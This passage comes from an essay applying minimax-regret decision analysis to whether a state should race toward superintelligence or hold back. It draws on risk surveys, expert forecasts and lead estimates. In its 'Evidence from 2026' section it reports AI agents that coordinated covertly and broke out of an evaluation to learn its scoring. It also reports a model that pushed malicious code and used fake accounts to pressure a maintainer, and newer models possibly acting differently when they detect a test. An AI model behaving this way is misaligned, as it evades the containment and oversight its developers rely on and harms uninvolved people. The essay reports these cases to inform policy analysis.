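Putting p = 0.02 into the payoff formulas gives the payoffs in the following table, with regrets in brackets. The regrets come from unrounded payoffs, so a few differ by 0.1 from what the printed payoffs would give.

| p = 2% | Cooperative | Opportunistic | Determined racer | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 91.1 (0) | 70.6 (4.6) | 70.6 (0) | **4.6** |
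| Unconditional restraint | 80 (11.1) | 29.4 (45.7) | 29.4 (41.2) | 45.7 |
| Conditional restraint | 78 (13.1) | 75.1 (0) | 63.7 (6.9) | 13.1 |
| Entente | 81.8 (9.4) | 68.0 (7.2) | 68.0 (2.6) | 9.4 |

Conditional restraint now has its highest regret against the cooperative rival. The home state would win that race nine times in ten and almost never lose control, so restraint means giving up a race worth 91 for a truce worth 78. Racing still carries some regret against an opportunist, because the home state has a 40 per cent chance of losing that race and a truce would probably have held.

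At 30 per cent the order is very different.

| p = 30% | Cooperative | Opportunistic | Determined racer | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 65.1 (14.9) | 50.4 (21.1) | 50.4 (3.1) | 21.1 |
| Unconditional restraint | 80 (0) | 21 (50.5) | 21 (32.5) | 50.5 |
| Conditional restraint | 78 (2.0) | 71.5 (0) | 45.5 (8.0) | **8.0** |
| Entente | 64.3 (15.7) | 53.5 (18.0) | 53.5 (0) | 18.0 |

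Racing is no longer the best reply to any of the three rivals. Unconditional restraint is best against the cooperative rival because it saves the cost of inspections, but it still has by far the largest maximum regret. Entente is best against the determined racer because cutting the 30 per cent risk of losing control by a quarter is worth more than the coalition costs to run. Still, no single strategy dominates racing, which beats conditional restraint against the determined racer and beats entente against the cooperative rival by less than a point.

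### Where racing gives way to conditional restraint

Around the switch, racing has its largest regret against the opportunist, where conditional restraint is the best reply:

(75.4 − 13p) − 72(1 − p) = 3.4 + 59p

This regret grows quickly with p. A home state that races bears the whole danger, while one that practises conditional restraint bears it only in the 20 per cent of cases where the opportunist cheats. Conditional restraint has its largest regret against the cooperative rival, where racing is the best reply:

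93(1 − p) − 78 = 15 − 93p

Setting the two equal gives

3.4 + 59p = 15 − 93p
152p = 11.6
p ≈ 7.6%

Both strategies then have a maximum regret of about 7.9. Above that point the base-case choice does not change. The maximum regret of conditional restraint falls to about 6 at a risk of 14.8 per cent and then rises slowly. When loss of control is certain, it is only about 17, while every other strategy has a maximum regret above 59.

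Against a rival that races from the start, racing earns 72(1 − p) and entente earns 69(1 − 0.75p), which are equal at a risk of about 14.8 per cent. Against a cooperative rival, the payoffs are 93(1 − p) and 83(1 − 0.75p), which are equal at about 32.5 per cent. Racing therefore dominates entente below 14.8 per cent, and entente dominates racing above 32.5 per cent. Between those values, the better choice depends on whether the rival races or cooperates.

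In the earlier two-strategy models, the regret rule favoured restraint only when the risk was some way above the level at which a state would want to hold back against a restrained rival. Here the rule selects conditional restraint from a risk of 7.6 per cent, although the home state would still rather race against a cooperative rival until the risk reaches 14 per cent, when 93(1 − p) falls below 80. The order is reversed because this model includes two things the earlier ones lacked. A plan to resume greatly reduces the loss from being left behind, and the prospect of inspections followed by a race keeps most opportunists to the agreement.

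### When the risk itself is unknown

So far p has been a single number, but a government that is unsure of it might assign probabilities to several values, even if it refuses to do so for its rival's intentions. The choice then depends only on the average, because every payoff in the table is linear in p. Suppose a government thinks it 80 per cent likely that the risk is 2 per cent and 20 per cent likely that it is 40 per cent. The average is 9.6 per cent, so the rule selects conditional restraint, even though the government thinks the 2 per cent table is probably right.

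A government might instead say only that p lies between 0 and an upper limit. Each pairing of a rival type with a value of p then becomes a separate column, and a strategy's maximum regret is its largest regret across all the columns. Only the two ends of the range need to be checked. For a given rival type, a strategy's regret is the highest payoff any strategy offers minus its own payoff. Each payoff is a straight line in p, so regret is convex in p and reaches its maximum at one end of the range.

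| Upper limit on p | Racing | Unconditional restraint | Conditional restraint | Entente |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **9.3** | 47.1 | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| 20% | 15.2 | 48.8 | 15.0 | **14.2** |
| 30% | 21.1 | 50.5 | **15.0** | 18.0 |
| 100% | 80.0 | 62.4 | **17.3** | 59.3 |

Racing has the lowest maximum regret if p_max, the upper limit on the estimated risk p of losing control, is below about 14.8 per cent. Entente has the lowest between 14.8 and 22.2 per cent, and conditional restraint above that. Near these thresholds, the maximum regret is 3.4 + 59p_max for racing, 6.4 + 38.75p_max for entente and 15 for conditional restraint. The figure for restraint is constant because its regret is greatest when p is zero and the home state has passed up a safe race against a cooperative rival.

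Under this rule, a state that is sure the risk is 10 per cent should choose conditional restraint, but one that knows only that the risk is at most 10 per cent should race, because it has to allow for the possibility that the risk is zero.

Surprisingly, entente can have the smallest worst-case regret even though it is not the best choice at any single value of p. With an upper limit of 20 per cent on p, racing does worst at the top of the range, with a regret of 15.2, and conditional restraint does worst at the bottom, with 15. Entente has a regret of 10 at the bottom and 14.2 at the top. This advantage is weak support for building an alliance, because it is always less than one point and disappears if the government is confident that the risk is at least about 3.1 per cent.

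If the risk of losing control, p, could be anything from 0 to 1, a government's best guess of p does not affect the choice. Conditional restraint has a maximum regret of about 17, compared with 80 for racing. Racing's maximum occurs when the race is certain to end in ruin and the rival would have held back. The choice is therefore the same whether the best guess is 1 per cent or 50 per cent, and a breakthrough in controlling AI can change it only by ruling out the high values of p.

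Some readers will reasonably reject this because the rule ignores evidence about the likelihood of disaster, which is what a government would most want to know. The regret of 80 also assumes that a race always ends in loss of control, which Savage might well have called nearly incredible. But the rule already selects conditional restraint once a government takes a risk of just over 22 per cent seriously, and dismissing a risk of zero as incredible only strengthens the case for it.

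### What researchers, forecasters and laboratory leaders estimate

The 2023 survey of AI researchers is still the standard reference, and the threshold falls between its median and its mean. Racing is the choice if p is set at the median of 5 per cent, and conditional restraint if it is set at the mean of 16.2 per cent. A government that gives every respondent equal weight should use the mean, since only the average of p then matters. One that distrusts the minority whose very high answers pull the mean up might prefer the median. Roussel and colleagues, who cite the survey to support their figure of 15 per cent for the risk of disaster from racing, note that between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers put the chance of such disasters at 10 per cent or more.

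Small differences in wording can also move the estimate across the threshold. AI Impacts runs the survey, and its *FAQ* reports that researchers' median answer was 5 per cent for three versions of the question and 10 per cent for the other. AI Impacts regards these answers as similar, and they do support its conclusion that the typical researcher sees a risk of at least 5 per cent. In the regret table, though, 5 and 10 per cent lead to different strategies. *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an older Scientific American article, went further and argued that the framing of the questions was to blame for the alarming answers.

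The choice of respondents matters even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent among people who answered almost the same question before an event about AI risk at Harvard. These people had chosen to attend, and their version of the question included the word "unimpeded", which brings it closer to asking about an all-out race.

The newest forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which surveyed a panel in May and June 2026. AI experts on the panel estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. They gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030, where "rapid" means AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

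| Median expert's forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Rapid progress resembles a race more closely, although one cautious country could also progress rapidly. Even then, the figure exceeds the threshold only if the forecast runs to 2100 rather than 2050. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would reach that scale, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first.

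People who lead AI companies or helped to found the field tend to give higher numbers. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports estimates of around 20 per cent from Elon Musk and 10 to 20 per cent from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Both are above the threshold, as is Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99.99 per cent. Yann LeCun, another pioneer and the founder of AMI Labs, gives no figure but thinks AI doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also gives no figure, but in September he saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*.

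Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a wild guess. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support them and that stating them as percentages gives them false authority. The figures also change when they are repeated. Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10 per cent was for "within the next decade", but Shendruk later gives the date as 2030. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. A government that accepted it would have to treat p as unknown, and under the rule it would then race only if it could still rule out values above about 15 per cent.

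Asking AI models does not settle the matter either, because their answers fall on both sides of the threshold. Kauk found that the typical estimate rose from 7 per cent for the cheapest models to 13.2 per cent for the most expensive, which tend to be more capable.

### Why a survey answer is not p

Because most surveys also cover futures without an all-out race, a respondent's answer is a blend:

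answer = (chance of a race × p) + (chance of no race × risk without a race)

Suppose a researcher answers 5 per cent, puts the chance of an all-out race at 50 per cent, and puts the risk without a race at 2 per cent. Then p, the risk with a race, is 8 per cent, because the average of 8 and 2 is 5. The table should use p, which is above the threshold even though the survey answer is below it. If the researcher thought a race was certain, p would be 5 per cent.

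The correction runs upwards only if racing makes AI more dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons why it would:

- A race leaves less time to work out how to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend, and draws money and people away from that work.
- Rivals find it harder to share safety research.
- Secrecy keeps the public and outside experts from examining the risks.
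- Developers loosen restraints to keep up, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

One counter-argument, made by Aschenbrenner and later by Amodei, is that a leading country could use some of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would do this, since it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

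Expert opinion also suggests that precautions make a large difference. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts estimated the chance of catastrophic harm from misaligned AI within five years. Their estimate was 9 per cent if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk, 8 points lower than if they carried on as they were. Neither figure can be used as p, because the experts may have pictured quite different efforts and they counted harms far less severe than loss of control as catastrophic. The gap between the figures is more useful because it suggests the same experts would give a noticeably higher figure for a reckless future than for a careful one.

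The outcome that surveys ask about also often differs from loss of control. The researchers' question covered human extinction and "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" caused by advances in AI. That includes a plague that terrorists designed with the help of an obedient AI, which would be a disaster but not a loss of control. Counting such cases makes the answer too high to use as p. The forecasting panel's threshold of 10 per cent of humanity introduces errors in both directions. It also includes deliberate misuse, but it leaves out a future where AI takes charge without killing many people, which the regret table would count as loss of control. Scribner notes that "doom" has no agreed meaning either, and can refer to extinction, the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

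The sizes of these corrections are unknown, so a survey median of 5 per cent is compatible with a p of 3 per cent or 10 per cent.

### Evidence from 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, investigated in August and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored.

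Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. It is relevant to p because the agents got past measures that their developer thought would contain them. They also did so together, and many plans for controlling AI rely on keeping systems apart. However, the agents were not trying to seize power or avoid being shut down.

How far this incident should move an estimate depends on how much more likely such an incident is in a world where a race would end in loss of control than in one where it would not. Multiplying the odds by that ratio gives the new odds. To reach the threshold of 7.6 per cent, the ratio has to be about 1.6 for someone starting at 5 per cent, about 4 for someone starting at 2 per cent, and about 69 for someone starting at 0.12 per cent. The incident could reasonably persuade someone who started at 5 per cent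 and had not expected anything like it not to race. A committed sceptic could accept all the facts and still want to race without being inconsistent. Someone who already expected such incidents has allowed for them and should barely change their estimate.

A second case from July is harder to interpret. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, but the model attacked just as often, according to *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026). Newer Claude models attacked less, which on its own would be a reason to lower p, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Rendall and colleagues point out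 that leading systems can often recognise a test and sometimes change their behaviour when they do, so the improvement may partly be due to newer models recognising tests more often.

### The case that the risk is low

The sceptics have a serious case that the risk is low. Scribner cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that present systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do and resisting shutdown. That leaves time for warnings, and a government frightened by a smaller disaster might impose strict controls before a larger one. But this is a better argument for a low risk in general than for a low p, because states in an all-out race are the least likely to stop for a warning.

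Other sceptics doubt that AI will become powerful enough to escape control, or at least that it will do so quickly. Rendall and colleagues mention the objection that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything. They also discuss the political scientist James Fearon, who asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is assumed to be beyond present understanding. They reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. If p is low because AI will stay fairly weak, winning the race would also be worth much less than the table assumes.

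Forecasters with good records in other fields have tended to be sceptical of the danger. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an earlier Forecasting Research Institute study, brought together 22 people who disagreed about it to work on the question. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" (people with proven forecasting records), put it at 0.12 per cent. The rule selects conditional restraint at 20 per cent and racing at 0.12 per cent, and neither figure is near the threshold.

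The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters and specialists on 38 questions from a 2022 tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. Overall, the two groups did about equally well. This gives a government no reason to prefer either group, and three years of short-range questions could hardly settle a disagreement about the rest of the century.

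Rendall and colleagues quote Rose Hadshar, who reviewed the evidence in 2023 and found it hard to be extremely confident that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk, or that it poses none. Her conclusion still seems right, and it is enough to rule out a settled belief that p is very close to zero, but not to tell whether p is above or below 7.6 per cent.

### The home state's estimate and the rival's

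Every p in the payoff formulas is the home state's own estimate. This includes the cells where the home state holds back and the rival races alone, because the home state judges for itself how dangerous the rival's project is. The rival's estimate, written q earlier, appears in none of the formulas, but q helps determine which column the home state is in. The government in the earlier example was a determined racer when q was below about 8 per cent, an opportunist between 8 and 40 per cent, and cooperative above that.

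The two estimates can therefore favour different strategies. Suppose the home state puts p at 5 per cent but learns that its rival is an opportunist with a q of 25 per cent. Conditional restraint is then worth 74.8 and racing 68.4, so the home state should offer a truce, even though its own estimate is below the threshold. Now suppose it puts p at 30 per cent and learns that its rival is a determined racer who thinks the risk is 2 per cent. The best reply is entente, at 53.5, because the rival won't stop however high the home state's estimate is.

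Knowing something about q, without knowing the rival's type for certain, can also change the threshold by ruling out a column.

| Types the rival might be | Risk at which the rule switches to conditional restraint |
|---|---|
| All three | 7.6% |
| Cooperative or opportunistic | 7.6% |
| Opportunistic or determined racer | 5.5% |
| Cooperative or determined racer | 21.3% |

The choice depends most on whether the rival is an opportunist, worried enough to keep a bargain under inspection but not enough to hold back unasked. If the home state could be sure that its rival was not one, racing would remain the choice until the risk reached about 21 per cent, because inspections add little against a rival that would hold back without them or one that would never hold back. The strongest evidence for conditional restraint would be evidence that the rival is an opportunist.

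Public evidence tends to move both governments' estimates. An incident like the one at Hugging Face is as visible in Beijing as in Washington, and it could raise p in one capital while turning a determined racer into an opportunist in the other. Private evidence may move only one estimate. If a government found a serious flaw in its own systems and kept it secret, p would rise but q would not, so the government would want a truce more but be no more likely to get one. Joint safety research, which Rendall and colleagues think could succeed even where other agreements fail, would tend to bring the estimates together. If the research went well, they might converge at a low figure, and the rival could then become harder to restrain just as restraint became less necessary.

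The home state may also affect q through what it says and does. Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear that China is racing to superintelligence, since they see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They warn that it may feel compelled to start if the idea that there is a race becomes widely accepted. In that case the rival would race because it feared being left behind, whatever its estimate of the danger. Roussel and colleagues leave for future work the case of rivals with different beliefs about the danger. The three columns deal with such rivals only roughly, by fixing the rival's type before the home state moves.

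## Which payoff assumptions change the choice

In the base case, conditional restraint has a maximum regret 3 points lower than the next best strategy when the risk of losing control is 10 per cent, and 10 points lower when it is 30 per cent. The table below changes one assumption at a time, keeping the others at their base values, and shows the point at which another strategy has the lowest maximum regret.

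| Assumption and base value | Switch at p = 10% | Switch at p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| f, chance of winning a race joined late (50%) | Below 46%, to racing | Below 33%, to entente |
| R, value of mutual restraint (80) | Below 78, to racing | Below 67, to entente |
| L, value of a safe win for the rival (30) | Above 40, to racing | None from 0 to 80 |
| d, chance that verification keeps an opportunist compliant (80%) | Below 65%, to racing | None |
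| k, coalition's risk as a multiple of p (0.75) | Below 0.39, to entente | Below 0.51, to entente |
| e, cost of running the coalition (10) | Below 7.3, to entente | Below 3.5, to entente |

At 10 per cent, small changes in the assumptions can change the choice. Lowering R by 2 points or f by 4 percentage points would change it to racing, and nobody can estimate either that precisely. The choice is much firmer at 30 per cent, where R would have to fall by 13 points or f by 17 percentage points, and two of the six assumptions make no difference. The exception is k, where a smaller improvement is enough to change the choice at 30 per cent than at 10, because a careful coalition has more danger to remove.

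### Where the switching points come from

The switching point for f at 10 per cent comes from two regrets. A race joined late is worth 0.9 × (30 + 70f), or 27 + 63f. Against a determined racer, racing at once is worth 64.8, so conditional restraint has a regret of

64.8 − (27 + 63f) = 37.8 − 63f

Racing has its largest regret against an opportunist, where conditional restraint usually secures a truce worth 78 and otherwise leads to the late race:

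0.8 × 78 + 0.2 × (27 + 63f) − 64.8 = 3 + 12.6f

The two are equal when 75.6f = 34.8, which gives an f of about 46 per cent.

When L varies, the relevant regret for conditional restraint is the one against a cooperative rival, where racing is worth 0.9 × (90 + 0.1L) and conditional restraint is worth 78. That regret is 3 + 0.09L. Against an opportunist, racing is worth 54 + 0.36L and conditional restraint is worth 71.4 + 0.09L, so racing's regret is 17.4 − 0.27L. The two regrets are equal when L is 40.

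At 10 per cent, a lower R hurts conditional restraint in two ways. It reduces the value of the truce that conditional restraint gets from a cooperative rival, and of the truce that racing would have lost against an opportunist. A lower d has only the second effect. Cutting k or e makes entente a better reply to every rival. A large enough cut makes it the best reply to a determined racer, which raises the regret of conditional restraint in that column.

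At 30 per cent, d no longer affects the choice. Even if every opportunist cheated, conditional restraint would have a regret of 8.0 against an opportunist, the same as against a determined racer. Racing and entente would still each have a regret of about 15 against a cooperative rival.

### Why fear of defeat can weaken the case for racing

At 10 per cent risk, racing is the better choice in the table only if L, the payoff from defeat, is above 40. The advantage of conditional restraint grows as L falls, so a state that dreads defeat has more reason to choose restraint, although one might expect it to race.

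The reason is that the home state can lose a race. If it races against an opportunist, the rival has a 36 per cent chance of winning safely (0.4 × 0.9). Under conditional restraint that chance is 9 per cent, because the rival has to cheat and then win (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9). Lowering L by one point therefore reduces the expected payoff of racing four times as much as that of conditional restraint. Against a determined racer, a lower L favours racing, since the rival's chance of a safe win is 36 per cent if the home state starts at once and 45 per cent if it starts late. But that gap is only 9 percentage points, compared with 27 against an opportunist.

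Katzke and Futerman give an apparent counterexample, in which the United States treats defeat as no better than ruin (an L of zero) and accepts a 10 per cent risk of ruin from building superintelligence to avoid a 20 per cent chance that China builds it. Building is the better choice there because the United States is already on the verge of success, so building removes the danger of defeat. If it had only a 60 per cent chance of finishing first, building would carry a 46 per cent chance of defeat or ruin (1 − 0.9 × 0.6), compared with 20 per cent for abstaining. Building is the better choice only if the chance of finishing first is above 89 per cent.

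Changing L can also require changing other payoffs. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the fear that the first atomic test would burn up the atmosphere: "Better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than risk the end of mankind. Someone who agrees with Compton should give L a high value, but should also raise R, because if ruin is that much worse than defeat, it is also that much worse than a truce. Suppose the distance between ruin and a safe win doubles while the distances between the other outcomes stay the same. When the payoffs are rescaled to run from 0 to 100, L rises to 65 and R to 90, and the points deducted for verification and for the coalition halve. At 10 per cent risk, the maximum regret is then 3.9 for conditional restraint, 7.9 for entente and 8.7 for racing. Raising only L to 65 would have switched the choice to racing.

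### How much lead a pause would cost

Most estimates put the American lead at well under a year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April. In a separate Epoch AI comparison, models whose weights anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by only four months since January. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the best downloadable model when it came out.

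Other measures suggest both smaller and larger gaps. Business Today (2026) reported that Stanford University's AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed", with the top American model 2.7 per cent ahead in March. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, was significantly below the frontier in hacking. It is hard to tell from a percentage difference in test scores how long the follower would need to catch up, so the estimates in months are more useful here.

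Months of lead convert roughly into f. Suppose a seven-month lead gives the home state its 60 per cent chance in an even race, and the rival gains a month for every month the home state pauses. Under the contest function that Roussel and colleagues use, the base f of 50 per cent then means the home state has lost its whole lead by the time it restarts, and an f of 46 per cent means it is nearly three months behind.

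| Lead at the start | Delay at which f reaches 46% | Delay at which f reaches 33% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 5.6 months | 11 months |
| 7 months | 9.8 months | 19 months |

With a seven-month lead, conditional restraint can therefore remain the preferred choice despite a delay of almost ten months if the risk is 10 per cent, or a year and a half if it is 30 per cent.

The rival might not gain a full month for each month of delay. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the relevant gap is the one that would exist if America slowed down. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, people and data from what those developers get from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and especially distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). A follower that depends on distillation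 has less to copy when the leader stops. The same dependence weakens the case for racing, because the rival gets some of the racer's gains.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the lead in months is the wrong thing to guard, because America's lasting advantage is in computing power, where it leads by about nine to one. One leading American laboratory has perhaps 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. At that speed, a laboratory three months behind would catch up in a little over three months. On that view, f could well be above 50 per cent.

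Parrack is discussing a slower pace of research while companies go on deploying AI, which is milder than the halt that conditional restraint might require. But the advantage in speed is worth much less if China can steal the models, which American laboratories are not on course to prevent. Companies also lose time while racing. Parrack counts failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release that have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. On balance, 50 per cent looks reasonable for a truce that fails within its first year, but the estimate isn't precise enough to rule out 45 per cent, which would change the choice at 10 per cent risk.

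### Whether a leader would spend its lead on safety

If k is 1, racing dominates entente at every level of risk short of certain ruin, because the coalition's better odds add less to the payoff than its overhead takes away. The case for entente in these tables therefore depends on the coalition being more careful than a lone racer would be, or having much lower overhead than assumed.

Calls for caution have increased. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) discusses new commitments that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made in September 2026. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must slow how fast their models improve, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face might have done catastrophic damage had they been more capable.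 An extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment research.

On its own, Anthropic has promised only to give outside evaluators access like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices. It leaves limits on pace to coordination, first between companies and then between governments. Some of the coordination between companies would need government help to be legal. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) adds principles for legislation and rejects the picture of AI risk as a roll of dice with fixed odds. The odds are not fixed for k either, because it depends on what developers and governments choose to do. A speech in favour of caution is therefore weak evidence for a low k until somebody accepts a delay.

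The lead may also be too short. Suppose careful work halved the risk every year, which is a generous reading of "greatly reduce". A coalition that spent all of a seven-month lead on careful work would lower k to 0.67. Reaching 0.39, the switching point at 10 per cent risk, would take 16 months, and 0.51 would take about a year.

A coalition that uses up its lead also gives up some of its chance of winning. If that chance fell from 70 to 60 per cent against a rival that races, entente would not be the choice at 10 per cent risk, even if k were zero. At 30 per cent risk, it would be the choice only if k were below 0.19. Rendall and colleagues also warn that China might start a preventive war before the leader had built anything, or refuse to be intimidated afterwards. Both possibilities count against entente, and the tables omit them.

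The other change that would favour entente is a smaller coalition burden, e. At 10 per cent risk, cutting e from 10 points to 7 is enough. There is almost no evidence on the size of e, so a reader who thinks that America's alliances already exist and that using them for this purpose would add little burden could reasonably choose entente.

### Whether cheating can be detected in time

The opportunist in the earlier example would hold back if it thought the chance of detection was above 57 per cent, but inspectors also have to catch a cheat in time. With a seven-month American lead, they have about ten months at 10 per cent risk. An 8 per cent chance of finding a secret project each month would add up to 57 per cent over that period. With a four-month lead, they would need a 14 per cent chance each month. These rates are modest for large training sites but much harder to achieve for a project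 that consists mostly of ideas.

Aarne and Petrie expect rapid detection to keep the chance of winning close to one half for the first side to cheat, which also supports the base value of f. But their model assumes that any detected violation ends the agreement, and they recognise that real evidence would be less clear. A government might refuse one inspection, or do private research on how to tamper with monitored chips. If inspectors found a secret data centre, the other side would wonder how many more there were, although the offender could try to restore trust by accepting more intrusive inspections.

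Amodei's embedded evaluators would make it easier to check companies that let them in, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's own staff. They would not find an undeclared state project, and Amodei treats compliance by authoritarian governments as a serious difficulty. Rendall and colleagues say that states might not accept the monitoring an agreement needs, and that better algorithms will probably let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. The evidence for a d above 65 per cent is therefore stronger early in a truce than several years later. A government that puts the risk at 10 per cent should plan to review its choice as the truce ages.

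### If restraint is dangerous too

So far R has included any danger that remains during a truce. If 80 is instead the value of a truce that ends safely, restraint can carry some risk and remain the choice, but it must be much safer than racing. A 2.5 per cent chance that the truce ends in loss of control lowers R to 78, which is enough to switch the choice to racing at a race risk of 10 per cent. At a race risk of 30 per cent, the truce could carry a risk of nearly 16 per cent before the choice switched to entente.

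A failed truce might also make the next race more dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that chips and algorithms could keep improving during a pause in AI development, making progress explosive once the pause ended. Aarne and Petrie see the same danger in agreements that detect violations without physically preventing them, because both sides would have large stocks of unrestricted chips ready to use. If the risk in a race joined late rose from 10 to about 14 per cent, racing at once would have the smaller maximum regret. If the risk started at 30 per cent, it would have to rise to about 43 per cent before entente had the smaller maximum regret.

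Bostrom lists many other ways for a pause to go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later ones, drive research underground or into the military, or require so much enforcement that governments become more totalitarian. Few of these have numbers attached, but they all lower R or f, and at 10 per cent risk neither can fall far before the choice changes.

### What a delay costs people alive today

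The choice also changes if the table uses the values of R and L converted earlier from other models. With Gan's values (R = 60, L = 20), the choice is racing at 10 per cent and entente at 30 per cent. With one pair from Roussel and colleagues (R = 83, L = 67), it is racing at 10 per cent and conditional restraint at 30 per cent.

Bostrom makes the strongest argument that R should be lower. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that worked as intended might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom therefore compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

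The simplest version of the argument considers only people now alive. They have about 40 more years to live on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everybody, raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below 97 per cent. By this measure, a permanent halt is worth about 3 on a scale where a safe launch today is worth 100. The table would then choose racing at 10 per cent risk and entente at 30. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years: if superintelligence added only 20 years to the original 40, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

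If the truce is only temporary and ends with a safe launch, and 2.5 per cent of people die each year while they wait, R stays above 78 for about ten years and above 67 for about 16. In Bostrom's models, some delay is usually best when the risk is substantial. Waiting makes sense as long as safety research reduces the risk of disaster faster than ordinary deaths reduce the benefit. If research cut the remaining risk at a continuous rate of 20 per cent a year, it would be best to launch at once if the risk started at 10 per cent, but to wait about five years if it started at 30 per cent, by which time it would have fallen to 11 per cent. The five-year truce would be worth about 79, almost exactly the base value of R.

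Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, but can shorten it if life after superintelligence would be much better than life now. Giving priority to the worst off shortens it, because the old and the sick cannot wait as long. The most useful time to pause is after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they deploy it widely, because they can then study the system itself. Bostrom calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A truce that stops both countries far short of that point would use up years of waiting when safety research is least productive.

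Critics reply that the choice of whose interests count determines the answer. If only the life-years of people now alive count, an AI disaster that kills everyone is little worse than everyone dying of old age with no further generations. Yet most people want their children to live on and humanity to continue. A patient who agrees to surgery risks only their own life, and the critics object to someone taking such a risk on behalf of everybody, including those who would refuse. They add that medical research might slow ageing without superintelligence, and that a badly aligned or tyrannically controlled AI could make life worse than death.

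Bostrom considers people's concern for relatives and concludes that the wishes of the young for their grandparents roughly cancel those of the old for their grandchildren. He deliberately leaves future generations for later work and says that the analysis does not by itself imply any policy. A government that cares about its country's survival beyond the lives of its present citizens should therefore set R higher than this calculation does. The argument is still good against a permanent ban, but much weaker against a truce of a few years. A government that counted only life expectancy would also have to raise L, since a cure from a rival's AI works just as well.

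### When two small changes combine

Changing one assumption at a time can make a choice look more robust than it is. At 10 per cent risk, conditional restraint remains the choice if f falls from 50 to 47 per cent or if d falls from 80 to 75 per cent, but not if both fall.

| Maximum regret at p = 10% | Racing | Conditional restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | 9.3 | **6.3** |
| f = 47% | 8.9 | **8.2** |
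| d = 75% | 8.3 | **6.3** |
| f = 47% and d = 75% | **7.9** | 8.2 |

The lower f raises the regret of conditional restraint against a determined racer, and both changes reduce the regret of racing against an opportunist. The two changes are likely to occur together, because inspectors who are slow to find a secret project give an opportunist more reason to start one and leave the home state further behind when it finds out.

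At 30 per cent risk, much larger changes in the same direction do not affect the choice. With f at 40 per cent and d at 65, the maximum regret is 12.9 for conditional restraint, 14.9 for racing and 15.7 for entente.

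## Objections to minimax regret and what other decision rules choose

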